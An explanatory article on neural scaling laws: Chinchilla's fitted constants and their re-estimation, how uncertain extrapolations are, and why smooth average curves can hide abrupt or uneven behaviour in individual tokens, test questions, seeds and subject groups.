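# Scaling Laws and Individual Differences Between Models, Tasks and Training Runs

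## What a scaling law predicts, and what it averages over

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's average error to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. To plan a large model, developers train a series of small ones, fit a curve to their errors and extend the curve to a model that would take hundreds of times more computation. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) call this workflow commonplace and name Chinchilla, PaLM and GPT-4 among the models planned this way.

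The curve describes an average, though. A single case, such as the next model's answer to a certain exam question or the outcome of one training run, can lie well off the curve.

### The basic terms

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it uses its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, to assign a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a program runs through a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

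The pretraining loss measures how badly the model does at this. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. Researchers report the average loss over many tokens. An average of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens was about 13.5%.

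Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. With N parameters and D tokens, the compute C is therefore roughly 6ND.

People rarely want a model just to predict web text, so they compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark that tests something useful, such as answering exam questions, is called a downstream task. A well-known example is MMLU, which has exam-like questions in 57 subjects.

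A model's recipe is everything the developer chooses about its training: the architecture, the data, the settings and any later training stages. Models of different sizes that share most of a recipe form a model family. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce different models.

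### From learning curves to Chinchilla

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models on increasingly large subsets of data sets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four fields the error followed a power law, so multiplying the data by a fixed factor multiplied the error by a fixed factor. The exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35, much shallower than the −0.5 or −1 that most theory predicted. Better architectures lowered the error without making the curve steeper.

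This was evidence of a regularity, but it did not yet let anyone compute the error of a specified model, as *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out. Kaplan and colleagues then found power laws in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Two models whose width-to-depth ratios differed by a factor of more than 20 had losses within 3% of each other.

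Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and little for more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one learning-rate schedule for all training lengths, which made short training look worse than it was. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation.

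### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in one formula, which is still the usual starting point:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

In the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, L is the pretraining loss and E is the loss of an ideal predictor. E is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training lets a model know which surname a novelist will pick. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training, and B/D^b is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The five constants, E, A, B, a and b, come from fitting the formula to observed losses.

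In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce that fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and got different constants.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
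| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| a | 0.34 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| b | 0.28 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The two sets of constants differed for two reasons. The original paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original team confirmed. At Chinchilla's scale, the first set of constants implies about 70 training tokens per parameter and the second about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had used a ratio of about 20, which their two other methods supported.

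With the parameter exponent a at about 0.35, increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the parameter term by 10^−0.35, or about 0.45. On the re-estimated constants, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.15 = 2.33. A model ten times larger trained on the same data has a parameter term of 0.16 and a loss of 2.13. The parameter term falls by more than half, but the total loss falls by only 8% because E and the data term don't change.

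*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter stays nearly constant as budgets grow because a and b are nearly equal. The ratio is only a rule for reaching the lowest loss at a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers deliberately train models far past this ratio because a small model is cheaper to run. Gadre and colleagues found that this over-training shifts the curve of loss against compute but leaves its exponent about the same.

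Researchers measure the constants in a scaling law, and for years nobody could derive them. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first theory that predicts the exponents for modern language models, using only statistics of the text. The theory covers the case where the amount of data limits performance, and they checked it on two data sets.

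### How much depends on the fitting

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses for 485 published models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. For each family, they fitted the formula to all but the largest model, then compared that model's predicted loss with its actual loss. Their best error was typically 4%. They did not expect much better, because changing the seed alone can move the loss by up to about 4%. Assuming instead that the largest model would be no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18%.

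Fitting to losses recorded throughout training, and not only the final ones, made predictions considerably more accurate. Leaving out the first 10 billion tokens of each run, where the loss is erratic, cut the error for the OPT and Pythia families from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. Five models were usually enough for a fit. Adding a larger model usually helped, but one unlucky run could make predictions worse, as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model did, and the researchers found no way to identify such runs in advance. All five constants differed between families, often greatly, but using another family's parameter term still sometimes worked. It predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% from 1-billion-parameter runs, but missed by 25% when extrapolating from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters in OPT.

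An error of 4% is small when choosing between two very different designs, but large compared with the loss that developers can still remove. Most of the loss is E, which no developer can reduce. At Chinchilla's size, the re-estimated formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is above E. Four percent of 1.97 is 0.08, half of that reducible loss. On the same constants, removing that half would take roughly fifty times the compute.

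This is why small ambiguities in a fit become large ones in a forecast. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to four published sets of runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread came from imperfect optimisation, since the standard fits fell short of the best possible ones by 2% to 180%. Better optimisation would not remove all of it, because on an artificial data set two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of about 75.

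Other papers have questioned the formula itself. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits Hoffmann's own runs well, but predicts held-out runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines the size and data terms differently and has a smaller extrapolation error in most of the paper's comparisons. So even the average is less certain far outside the fitted range than a straight line on a chart suggests.

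### What the loss averages over

The most obvious average is over tokens. Kaplan and colleagues averaged the loss over contexts of 1,024 tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues defined it as an expectation over the whole distribution of text. An easy token, such as one in the second half of a common phrase, counts as much as the one token in a proof whose prediction depends on understanding the proof.

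Because the loss is an average over tokens, it is also an average over subject areas, with weights that the developer sets. The training mix for Hoffmann's runs was 45% general web pages, 30% books, 10% a second web collection, 10% news, 4% computer code and 1% Wikipedia. The researchers measured the loss on this text during training, so those shares are roughly the weights. If a model's loss on code rose by 0.1 and nothing else changed, the average would rise by 0.004. That is too small to see in the losses that Besiroglu and colleagues read off the published chart, which were precise only to about 0.01.

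Laws for downstream performance usually average over tasks as well. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using experiments with a twentieth of the compute. They describe single tasks as difficult to predict. They chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one small model had beaten chance by ten points.

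Averaging over seeds is less common because it requires repeating the same run several times. Hestness and colleagues took the median across runs with different seeds in part of their translation work. When there is only one run per size, the fitted curve smooths over the variation between seeds without measuring it.

Researchers also choose which runs to fit. Hoffmann's first method keeps only the lowest loss at each level of compute. All the standard fits of Hoffmann's formula here use the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs from a group with losses up to 70% above those of runs with similar compute. Gadre and colleagues searched through 435 small models and dropped the poor ones, along with a cluster that had done suspiciously well. These steps are sensible for finding a trend, but they also make the points on a published chart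 lie closer to the line than we should expect a new, untuned run to.

### The parts of a single score

A particular model's score on a particular task can be written as a sum:

score = trend + recipe effect + task-by-model effect + seed effect + measurement error

The trend is the score the fitted curve predicts for a task at a given model size, amount of data or compute. Everything else makes up the residual, which is the difference between the actual score and the predicted one.

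The recipe effect is the part of a model's residual that its recipe adds on all tasks alike. It can be large. Choshen and colleagues cite two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model whose losses differ by 40%, one from before and one from after its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code. The size of the effect depends on which models the trend is fitted to, because a curve fitted to a single family has that family's recipe built into its constants, while a curve fitted to many families leaves the recipe's effect in the residual.

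The task-by-model effect is what remains when a model is better or worse at one task than its general level would suggest. Chinchilla and Gopher give an example. The re-estimated formula puts their losses at 1.97 and 2.00, a difference of just over 1%. On MMLU Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla was ahead in 51 of the 57 subjects and level in two, but it was behind in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. (The comparison is not purely one of size and data, since Chinchilla also had a different optimiser and a slightly different way of cutting text into tokens.)

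The seed effect is how much the result would change if the developer repeated the run and changed only the seed. Measurement error comes from the test. If a model would get 70% right in the long run, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, which is enough to reverse a close comparison in one subject.

Separating the last three parts requires both repeated runs with different seeds and longer or repeated tests. A surprising score from a single released model is therefore weak evidence about what caused it.

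### Three separate questions

People who ask whether scaling is predictable may have any of three things in mind. One is whether the average follows the trend. Another is how widely single cases spread around it. The third is whether the order persists, so that the recipe that does best at small scale, or the task with the lowest error, is still in front at large scale. An invented example keeps them apart. Three recipes, each trained at three levels of compute, have these error rates on some test:

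| | 1× compute | 10× compute | 100× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 36% | 20% | 11% |
| Recipe B | 40% | 22% | 10% |
| Recipe C | 44% | 18% | 9% |
| Average | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Best minus worst, as a share of the average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The average follows a perfect power law, halving with every tenfold increase in compute, and the relative spread is constant. But the recipes' order reverses between the smallest and largest runs, so a developer who chose recipe A from the small trials would have ended up with the worst of the three. Suppose instead that recipe A had scored 36%, 18% and 9%, recipe B 40%, 20% and 10%, and recipe C 44%, 22% and 11%. The average and relative spread in the bottom two rows would be the same, but the developer would have picked the best recipe.

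The three questions therefore require different data. A few runs at different scales can answer the first. The second requires several comparable runs at the same scale, and the third requires following the same recipes or tasks across scales.

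## How a smooth average can arise from abrupt parts

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as its developers add parameters and data, but its loss on a given kind of token may not. Psychologists had the same problem much earlier, when they used learning curves averaged over groups to infer how individuals learn.

### Averaged learning curves in psychology

People get faster at a task with practice, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. Psychologists have mostly used one of two formulas for a person's mean response time after t trials:

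- power law: m + g·t^(−r)
- exponential law: m + g·e^(−rt)

Here m is the response time the person would reach after unlimited practice, g is the total time that practice can save, and r is the rate of learning. Each trial removes a constant fraction of the remaining gap between the current response time and m under the exponential law, but under the power law that fraction is r/t, so it is ten times smaller at trial 100 than at trial 10. If each person followed a power law, people would get worse at learning the task as they practised it, perhaps because the quick ways to improve run out first.

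Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) describe in *Refining the Law of Practice* how the power law became accepted. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom averaged the data from each of 15 experiments over its participants and found that the power function fitted all 15 averages better than the exponential. Psychologists came to call this the Power Law of Practice and built several theories of memory and skill around it.

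William Estes warned in 1956 that the shape of a group's learning curve does not reveal the shape of the individual curves. Suppose that half the people in a group close 50% of their remaining gap in every session and the other half close 10%. The group's average gap shrinks by 30% in the first session but by 10% in the eleventh. Each person still learns at the same rate, but by then the fast learners have almost no gap left, so the slow learners account for nearly all of the average. With a wider range of learning rates, the average can come very close to a power law. If each person's remaining gap at time t is e^(−rt), and the rates r follow an exponential distribution with mean q, the average gap is exactly 1/(1 + qt), which approaches a power law with exponent −1 for large t.

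Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort tested this in 2000 by fitting both formulas separately to each participant and condition in 17 data sets. The exponential fitted better in the majority of cases, and they proposed to repeal the power law. Evans and colleagues (Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort among them) later pointed out that, with the term m included, an exponential function can be more flexible than a power function, so it may fit better whether or not it is the true curve. They compared the formulas again on the same 17 data sets and one more, using a method that takes flexibility into account. In a clear majority of the experimental tasks, the best formula was a delayed exponential, in which learning starts slowly, speeds up and then slows down again.

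In the added experiment, people checked sums such as F + 9 = O, where the answer is the ninth letter after F. On some items, their response times stayed high for a while and then fell rapidly, almost in a jump, as would happen if they switched from counting to remembering the answer.

### What a group curve does and does not show

A power law in the average doesn't imply that any individual follows a power law, that anyone's rate of learning declines, or that individuals improve gradually. If each person goes from failing to succeeding in a single trial, the group's success rate is the share of people who have already switched, and that share can follow any rising curve. The exponent of the group curve may also reflect how much people differ rather than the learning rate of a typical person.

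An average curve still supports some inferences. A new group from the same population should produce about the same average curve. The average also puts limits on individuals. For example, if the average error rate is 1%, at most 2% of people can have an error rate of 50% or more. Averaging also preserves the shape of the individual curves in special cases, such as when everyone follows an exponential law with the same rate and people differ only in where they start and finish.

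A group curve can also be evidence against a theory of individual learning. The theory and an assumption about how people differ together imply a particular group curve. If the observed curve differs, at least one of them is wrong. A match is much weaker evidence for them, because many other combinations would produce the same curve.

All of this applies to scaling laws if we replace people with tokens and practice with training compute. A smooth curve of average loss does not show whether the loss on any one token will fall gradually, suddenly or not at all.

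### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out how a scaling law could arise entirely from sudden steps. They suppose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or some other basic skill. (The word "quantization" also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning, storing numbers at low precision.) They make three assumptions:

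- A network has either learned a given skill or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which skills it has learned.
- Networks learn skills in order of how useful they are for reducing the loss, which here means how often prediction calls for them.
- How often prediction calls for a skill falls as a power law in the skill's rank.

Number the skills from the most used to the least used. The share of tokens whose prediction needs skill k is then

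p_k = k^−(a+1) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version each token needs exactly one skill, and learning that skill takes the loss on the token from a fixed high value to a fixed low value. Once a network has learned the first n skills, the only tokens still at the high value are those that need skill n+1 or a later one. The fraction of the reducible loss that remains is therefore p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) and so on. For large n this sum is close to an integral:

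∫ k^−(a+1) dk from n to infinity = n^−a / a

So the remaining loss falls as n^−a, a power law in the number of skills.

With a = 1, the frequencies fall as 1/k². The network needs the most common skill for 61% of tokens, the second for 15% and the hundredth for about one token in 16,000. The remaining loss then looks like this:

| Skills learned | Share of the reducible loss that remains | Fall in that remainder when the network learns one more skill |
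|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

The last column shows why the curve looks smooth. When the model learns a skill, the loss on the tokens that need it drops from the high value to the low one in a single step. But each skill accounts for a smaller share of what remains than the one before, so by the thousandth skill the step is far too small to see in the average. Real exponents are lower than 1, which makes the curve shallower.

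Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a network with ten times the parameters has room for ten times the skills, and the loss falls as N^−a. They also assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. Since later skills are rarer, a network with ten times the data learns only 10^(1/(a+1)) times as many skills, and the loss falls as D^−(a/(a+1)). With a = 1, it would need a hundred times the data to learn ten times the skills.

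Requiring many examples to learn a feature also makes the curve steadier, because chance matters less. Michaud and colleagues compare their model with an earlier one by Marcus Hutter, in which a single example is enough. Hutter's model also produces a power law on average, but with high variance, because chance partly determines whether a rare feature appears in a given training set.

In principle the model offers a way to forecast particular abilities. If we knew how often a skill would help to predict the training text, we could work out how much data a network would need before learning it, and a skill ten times rarer would need ten times the data. The loss curve can't supply that frequency. It indicates roughly how many skills a network has learned, but not whether long division is among them. A task would improve gradually if it drew on skills spread widely through the ranking, and suddenly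 if it depended on one skill or on several of similar rank. (Whether the sudden improvements reported on benchmarks are real in this sense is part of the debate about emergence.)

### Where the exponents disagree

Under the model, the two exponents in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula should satisfy b = a/(a+1). With a at about 0.35, b should be about 0.26, which is close to the original estimate of 0.28 but well below Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected 0.37.

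*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a later paper co-written by Michaud, reports a similar mismatch. The quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well, but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper offers an alternative, the Domino model. In the quantization model, the time needed to learn a skill grows in proportion to its rarity, so rare skills take extremely long to learn. The optimisers that developers use adapt the size of their adjustments, so models learn rare skills faster. In the Domino model, the time to reach the nth skill is therefore proportional to n, and the exponents for parameters and training steps are equal. This is closer to published scaling laws, although the paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes them.

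This counts against the assumptions about learning speed more than against the idea of discrete skills, which the Domino model keeps. But producing a power law is not much evidence for the original model, because many models do that and this one gets one of the two exponents wrong.

### What happens to the loss on individual tokens

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial data set of 500 subtasks that satisfied their assumptions. In each subtask, a small network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to determine whether three particular digits included an odd or even number of ones. Extra digits in the input identified the subtask. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4.

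The average loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, earlier for common subtasks than for rare ones. The match was less close for network size than for data. The researchers suggest that a network's random starting values may influence which subtasks it learns, and only their data experiments held the seed and the size fixed. The experiment shows that smooth scaling can consist entirely of abrupt drops, at least when the data is designed that way.

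For real language, they used Pythia, a set of published models trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same text. They measured the loss of seven of these models on about 10 million test tokens. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. The average loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smallest models. The largest did not fit the curve, so they left it out of the estimate.

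Most tokens had a loss close to zero, and larger models had more such tokens. These easy tokens add almost nothing to the average, which comes mostly from tokens with a loss of around 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the correct token a probability between about 3% and 0.1%. Many language tokens had intermediate losses, so the losses did not split into two clusters as they did in the artificial data, where each subtask was either solved or unsolved.

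On some individual tokens, the loss dropped sharply between one model size and the next, but more typically it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues describe this difference with two terms from genetics. A monogenic token depends on a single skill, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, and its loss drops once. A polygenic token depends on many skills, and its loss falls a little each time the network learns one. On this reading, most tokens are polygenic.

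They also looked for the skills. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they computed the gradient, which describes how training on that token would adjust the parameters. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same parts to predict both. Sorting the tokens by this similarity produced many groups that made sense to people, such as one in which the model continued a numbered sequence.

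If the groups are skills, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law. Michaud and colleagues expected an exponent of about −1.08, based on the 0.083 above, and measured −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it. The 0.083 describes how the whole loss falls, while the theory is about the loss above its floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives an exponent of about 0.35 for that part, which would imply −1.35 for the group sizes and fit the measurement equally well. The method also assigns every token to one skill, which the researchers themselves call likely unrealistic.

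They also say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than a huge number of tiny skills. They acknowledge that some skills may require others first, although they treat skills as independent, and that a sharp drop on a token might be noise, because they had only one training run at each size. The theory is hard to refute with curves of this kind because it can explain a sharp drop as one skill and gradual improvement as many.

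### A power law without discrete skills

The smooth alternative starts from the statistics of the data. Millidge (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars, Not Ourselves*, argues that scaling laws are a property of data sets and that the network's architecture changes only the coefficients. This fits what Hestness and colleagues found when they compared architectures.

Suppose each piece of data is a list of numbers. The data's covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. Its eigenvectors are patterns in the data, and each pattern's eigenvalue is the variance it accounts for. Some patterns account for a lot of the variance and others for very little. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. According to Millidge, the spectrum of natural text and images falls as a power law, and a network learns each pattern at a rate proportional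 to its eigenvalue. Larger models and longer training then pick up finer and finer patterns.

Researchers had already worked out mathematical versions of this idea. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) derived a scaling law in both parameters and data from a model simple enough to solve exactly, in which a network combines fixed random features of the data.

The simplest linear version shows how close the two accounts are. Let the eigenvalue of pattern k be v_k, falling as k^−(a+1), and suppose that all patterns would matter equally to the answer if they had the same variance. After t training steps the remaining error is proportional to

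v_1·e^(−c·v_1·t) + v_2·e^(−c·v_2·t) + v_3·e^(−c·v_3·t) + ...

where c depends on the step size. Each term is an exponential curve with its own rate, like the individual learners in the psychology experiments, and the sum is again close to a power law. It falls as t^−(a/(a+1)), which is exactly the exponent that the original quantization model gives for training steps. If a network has room for only the first n patterns, the variance it misses falls as n^−a, which is also the same. So the average loss can't tell us which account is right. This simple linear version also shares the low exponent for training, so the mismatch with the corrected value of b counts against both.

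### How to tell the two accounts apart

The two explanations should differ in how fast single parts of the loss fall during a training run. In the linear version, the error on any one pattern follows an exponential curve, so reaching 90% learned takes about 22 times as many training steps as reaching 10%, whichever pattern it is. If the loss on a token stayed level for a long time and then collapsed before the number of training steps doubled, discrete skills would explain it easily and the linear version would not.

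A sharp drop in a single run could be noise. A better experiment would train many models with the same recipe but different seeds, save checkpoints often, and track the loss on the same tokens in every run. If the skills are discrete, each run's loss on a token that depends on one of them should plateau and then drop, though perhaps at different times. Partway through training, the losses on that token should form two clusters, with few runs in between. If learning is smooth, most runs should have intermediate losses that fall together.

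Michaud and colleagues suggest a similar experiment across model sizes, to check whether the mean loss over several seeds still drops sharply. A sharp drop would be good evidence for a discrete skill, but a smooth mean would be inconclusive, because runs whose losses drop sharply at different sizes also have a smooth mean. This is the same problem that arises when averaging over people, so the experimenter would have to look at the runs one by one.

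Even this would work only for tokens that depend on one skill or a few. If a token depends on hundreds of small skills, its loss will fall smoothly on either account. Researchers would then have to look inside the network for separate components and test whether removing one raises the loss on tokens that need that skill without changing the loss on other tokens.

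## Differences between test examples and between subject areas

Suppose a small model scores 74% on a test and a large one scores 84%. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the large model got right everything the small one did plus another 10% of the questions, or whether it gained 15% and lost 5%.

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, tried to separate these cases. They used BERT, an early kind of language model that developers pretrain on general text and then fine-tune, or train a little further, on labelled examples of one task. They pretrained five sizes, from MINI (4 layers) to LARGE (24 layers). The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions on the website Quora ask the same thing (QQP), and whether a remark about a film is favourable (SST-2). These models are tiny by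 today's standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but most studies of newer models have lacked the repeated runs that made this one informative.

### Why one run per size is not enough

Training one model of each size and counting the questions that only the smaller one gets right does not isolate the effect of size, because two models of the same size disagree about as much as two models of different sizes. On MNLI, LARGE was worse than the next size down, BASE, on 4.5% of questions and better on 7%. When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the same BASE model twice with different seeds, the two copies gave different answers to about 8% of the questions, though their accuracies differed by only 0.1%. The figure rose to nearly 11% when the pretraining seed differed.

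Single answers can vary a lot between runs while the total score hardly moves, because the lucky and unlucky answers nearly cancel. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions. On 8,000 of them the seed makes no difference, and on each of the other 2,000 a run has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the rest. Two runs will differ on average on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the uncertain questions, or 8.4% of the whole test, but the standard deviation of the total score is only 0.2 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

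### Instance accuracy and the random baseline

To get around this, they defined the instance accuracy of a question as the probability that a model of a given size answers it correctly, across all the seeds the developer might have used. They pretrained 10 models of each size, fine-tuned each one 5 times, and estimated instance accuracy as the fraction of the 50 runs at that size that answered correctly. A question "decays" if its instance accuracy is lower for the larger size.

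Even with 50 runs, some questions will seem to decay by bad luck. To see how many, Zhong and colleagues took the 10 small and 10 large pretrained models and divided them into two mixed groups, each with 5 small and 5 large. Both groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them is chance. This gives a bound that holds on average for any threshold t:

share of questions that truly decay ≥ (share that fall by at least t from small to large) − (share that fall by at least t between the mixed groups)

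The bound works because, on a question where the large models are at least as good as the small ones, a big apparent fall is no more likely in the real comparison than in the mixed one. The mixed comparison therefore produces at least as many false alarms, so any extra falls in the real comparison must come from questions where the large models are worse.

The proof requires independent runs, and five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model aren't independent. Zhong and colleagues therefore combined each set of five into a single predictor, leaving 10 per size. Between MINI and LARGE, instance accuracy on MNLI fell by at least 40 points on 4.2% of questions, compared with 0.35% between the mixed groups, so LARGE is truly less accurate than MINI on at least 3.9% of questions. They chose the threshold that gave the highest bound, and they estimate that this choice inflates the bound by up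 to a tenth. On about one question in 200, all ten MINI predictors were right and all ten LARGE predictors were wrong.

LARGE's overall accuracy was 2 to 10 points higher than MINI's across the three tasks, but it did worse than MINI on at least 1 to 4% of questions, depending on the task.

### What the lost questions had in common

The larger models may have been right and the answer key wrong. The first author checked 100 questions per task without knowing which were ordinary questions and which were ones where accuracy had fallen by at least 90 points.

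| Task | Label correct, decaying questions | Label correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66% | 86% |
| QQP | 60% | 87% |
| SST-2 | 55% | 88% |

More than half of the decaying questions had correct labels, about 10% had plainly wrong labels, and most of the rest had debatable or unclear ones. Labeling problems therefore explain some of the losses, but there are far too many correctly labeled questions to attribute to chance. Zhong and colleagues read through them and found no pattern.

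A question's gains at one step in model size weakly predict its gains at the next. To test this, they compared only questions on which MEDIUM did about equally well, because a question that has already gone from 0% to 100% has no room left to gain. The correlation between the gains from MINI to MEDIUM and those from MEDIUM to LARGE was zero without this restriction, but between 0.03 and 0.33 on MNLI with it. This means that if MEDIUM gets two questions right equally often, LARGE tends to do better on the one that MINI got right less often. With closer sizes (SMALL, MEDIUM and BASE), the correlations ran from 0.07 to 0.40, though a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance.

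Luck also matters more as models get better. If a question's instance accuracy is p, its error rate can be split into a systematic part and a part due to seeds:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

From MINI to LARGE, the systematic part of the average error on MNLI fell from 20.3% to 11.1%. The part due to seeds only fell from 5.3% to 5.0%, so its share of all errors grew from about a fifth to nearly a third. Most of the error due to seeds came from fine-tuning.

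### Newer models, but single runs

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from four families, the largest with over 200 billion parameters, on 29,386 questions about images. They compared every pair of models within a family on each category of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one.

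That count is weak evidence by itself. Only 133 of the 375 cases, or 1.3% of all the comparisons, pass the usual 5% significance test before any correction for the number of comparisons. A 5% test can give more significant results than that by chance, even when the two members of every pair are equally good.

Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones by much too wide a margin to be chance. On 132 image-forensics questions, a model with 2 billion parameters got 30 right that its 30-billion-parameter relative got wrong, and the reverse never happened. But the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is debatable how much larger it is. The comparison is cleaner for the Molmo 2 models, where the 4-billion-parameter version scored 79% on jigsaw questions and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 59%. However, Saxena and colleagues had only one training run per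 model, and the training recipe may differ between sizes. Their results show that the larger model can be the worse choice for a particular job, but not that its size is the reason.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared models of up to 10 billion parameters with models of 70 billion or more on 1,485 problems from text benchmarks. The small models had higher average accuracy on 115 of the problems (7.7%), by 28 points on average. Hakim attributes this to large models introducing errors by writing overly long answers. When he told seven models to answer the 115 problems briefly, the large models' accuracy rose by 26 points and the small models' fell by 3.

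Verbosity may well be part of the explanation, but selection could produce much the same result. If we pick problems on which large models happened to do badly, almost any change of prompt will narrow the gap because it gives them another try. The large models moved ahead on two of the five benchmarks, as we'd also expect if their earlier failures were partly bad luck. On BoolQ, a reading test, the gap stayed at about 24 points. A random baseline like the one Zhong and colleagues used, with small and large models shuffled between the two groups, would show how many of the 115 to expect by chance.

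### Relative scaling laws

Averaging over a group of test examples, such as all questions on law or all text written in Nigeria, removes much of the noise found in single examples while leaving differences between groups visible. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) measures how these differences change with training compute.

They start by assuming that the error on each group follows its own power law in compute C. For a baseline group the error is k₁·C^(−r₁), and for the group of interest it is k₂·C^(−r₂). Dividing one by the other gives the relative scaling law:

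ratio of errors = (k₂/k₁) · C^(r₁ − r₂)

The ratio is also a power law. The relative gap widens if the baseline group improves faster (r₁ − r₂ is positive) and narrows if the other group does.

For example, if the baseline group's error fell by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute and the other group's by 18%, the exponents would be 0.097 and 0.086. The ratio of the other group's error to the baseline group's would grow as C^0.011.

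| Training compute (FLOP) | Baseline group's error | Other group's error | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 10^19 | 1.60 | 1.97 | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| 10^20 | 1.28 | 1.61 | 1.26 | 0.33 |

Both groups improve a great deal. The second goes from 20% behind the first to 26% behind, but the absolute difference between them shrinks. Whether the gap is growing therefore depends on the measure, and Held and colleagues use the ratio.

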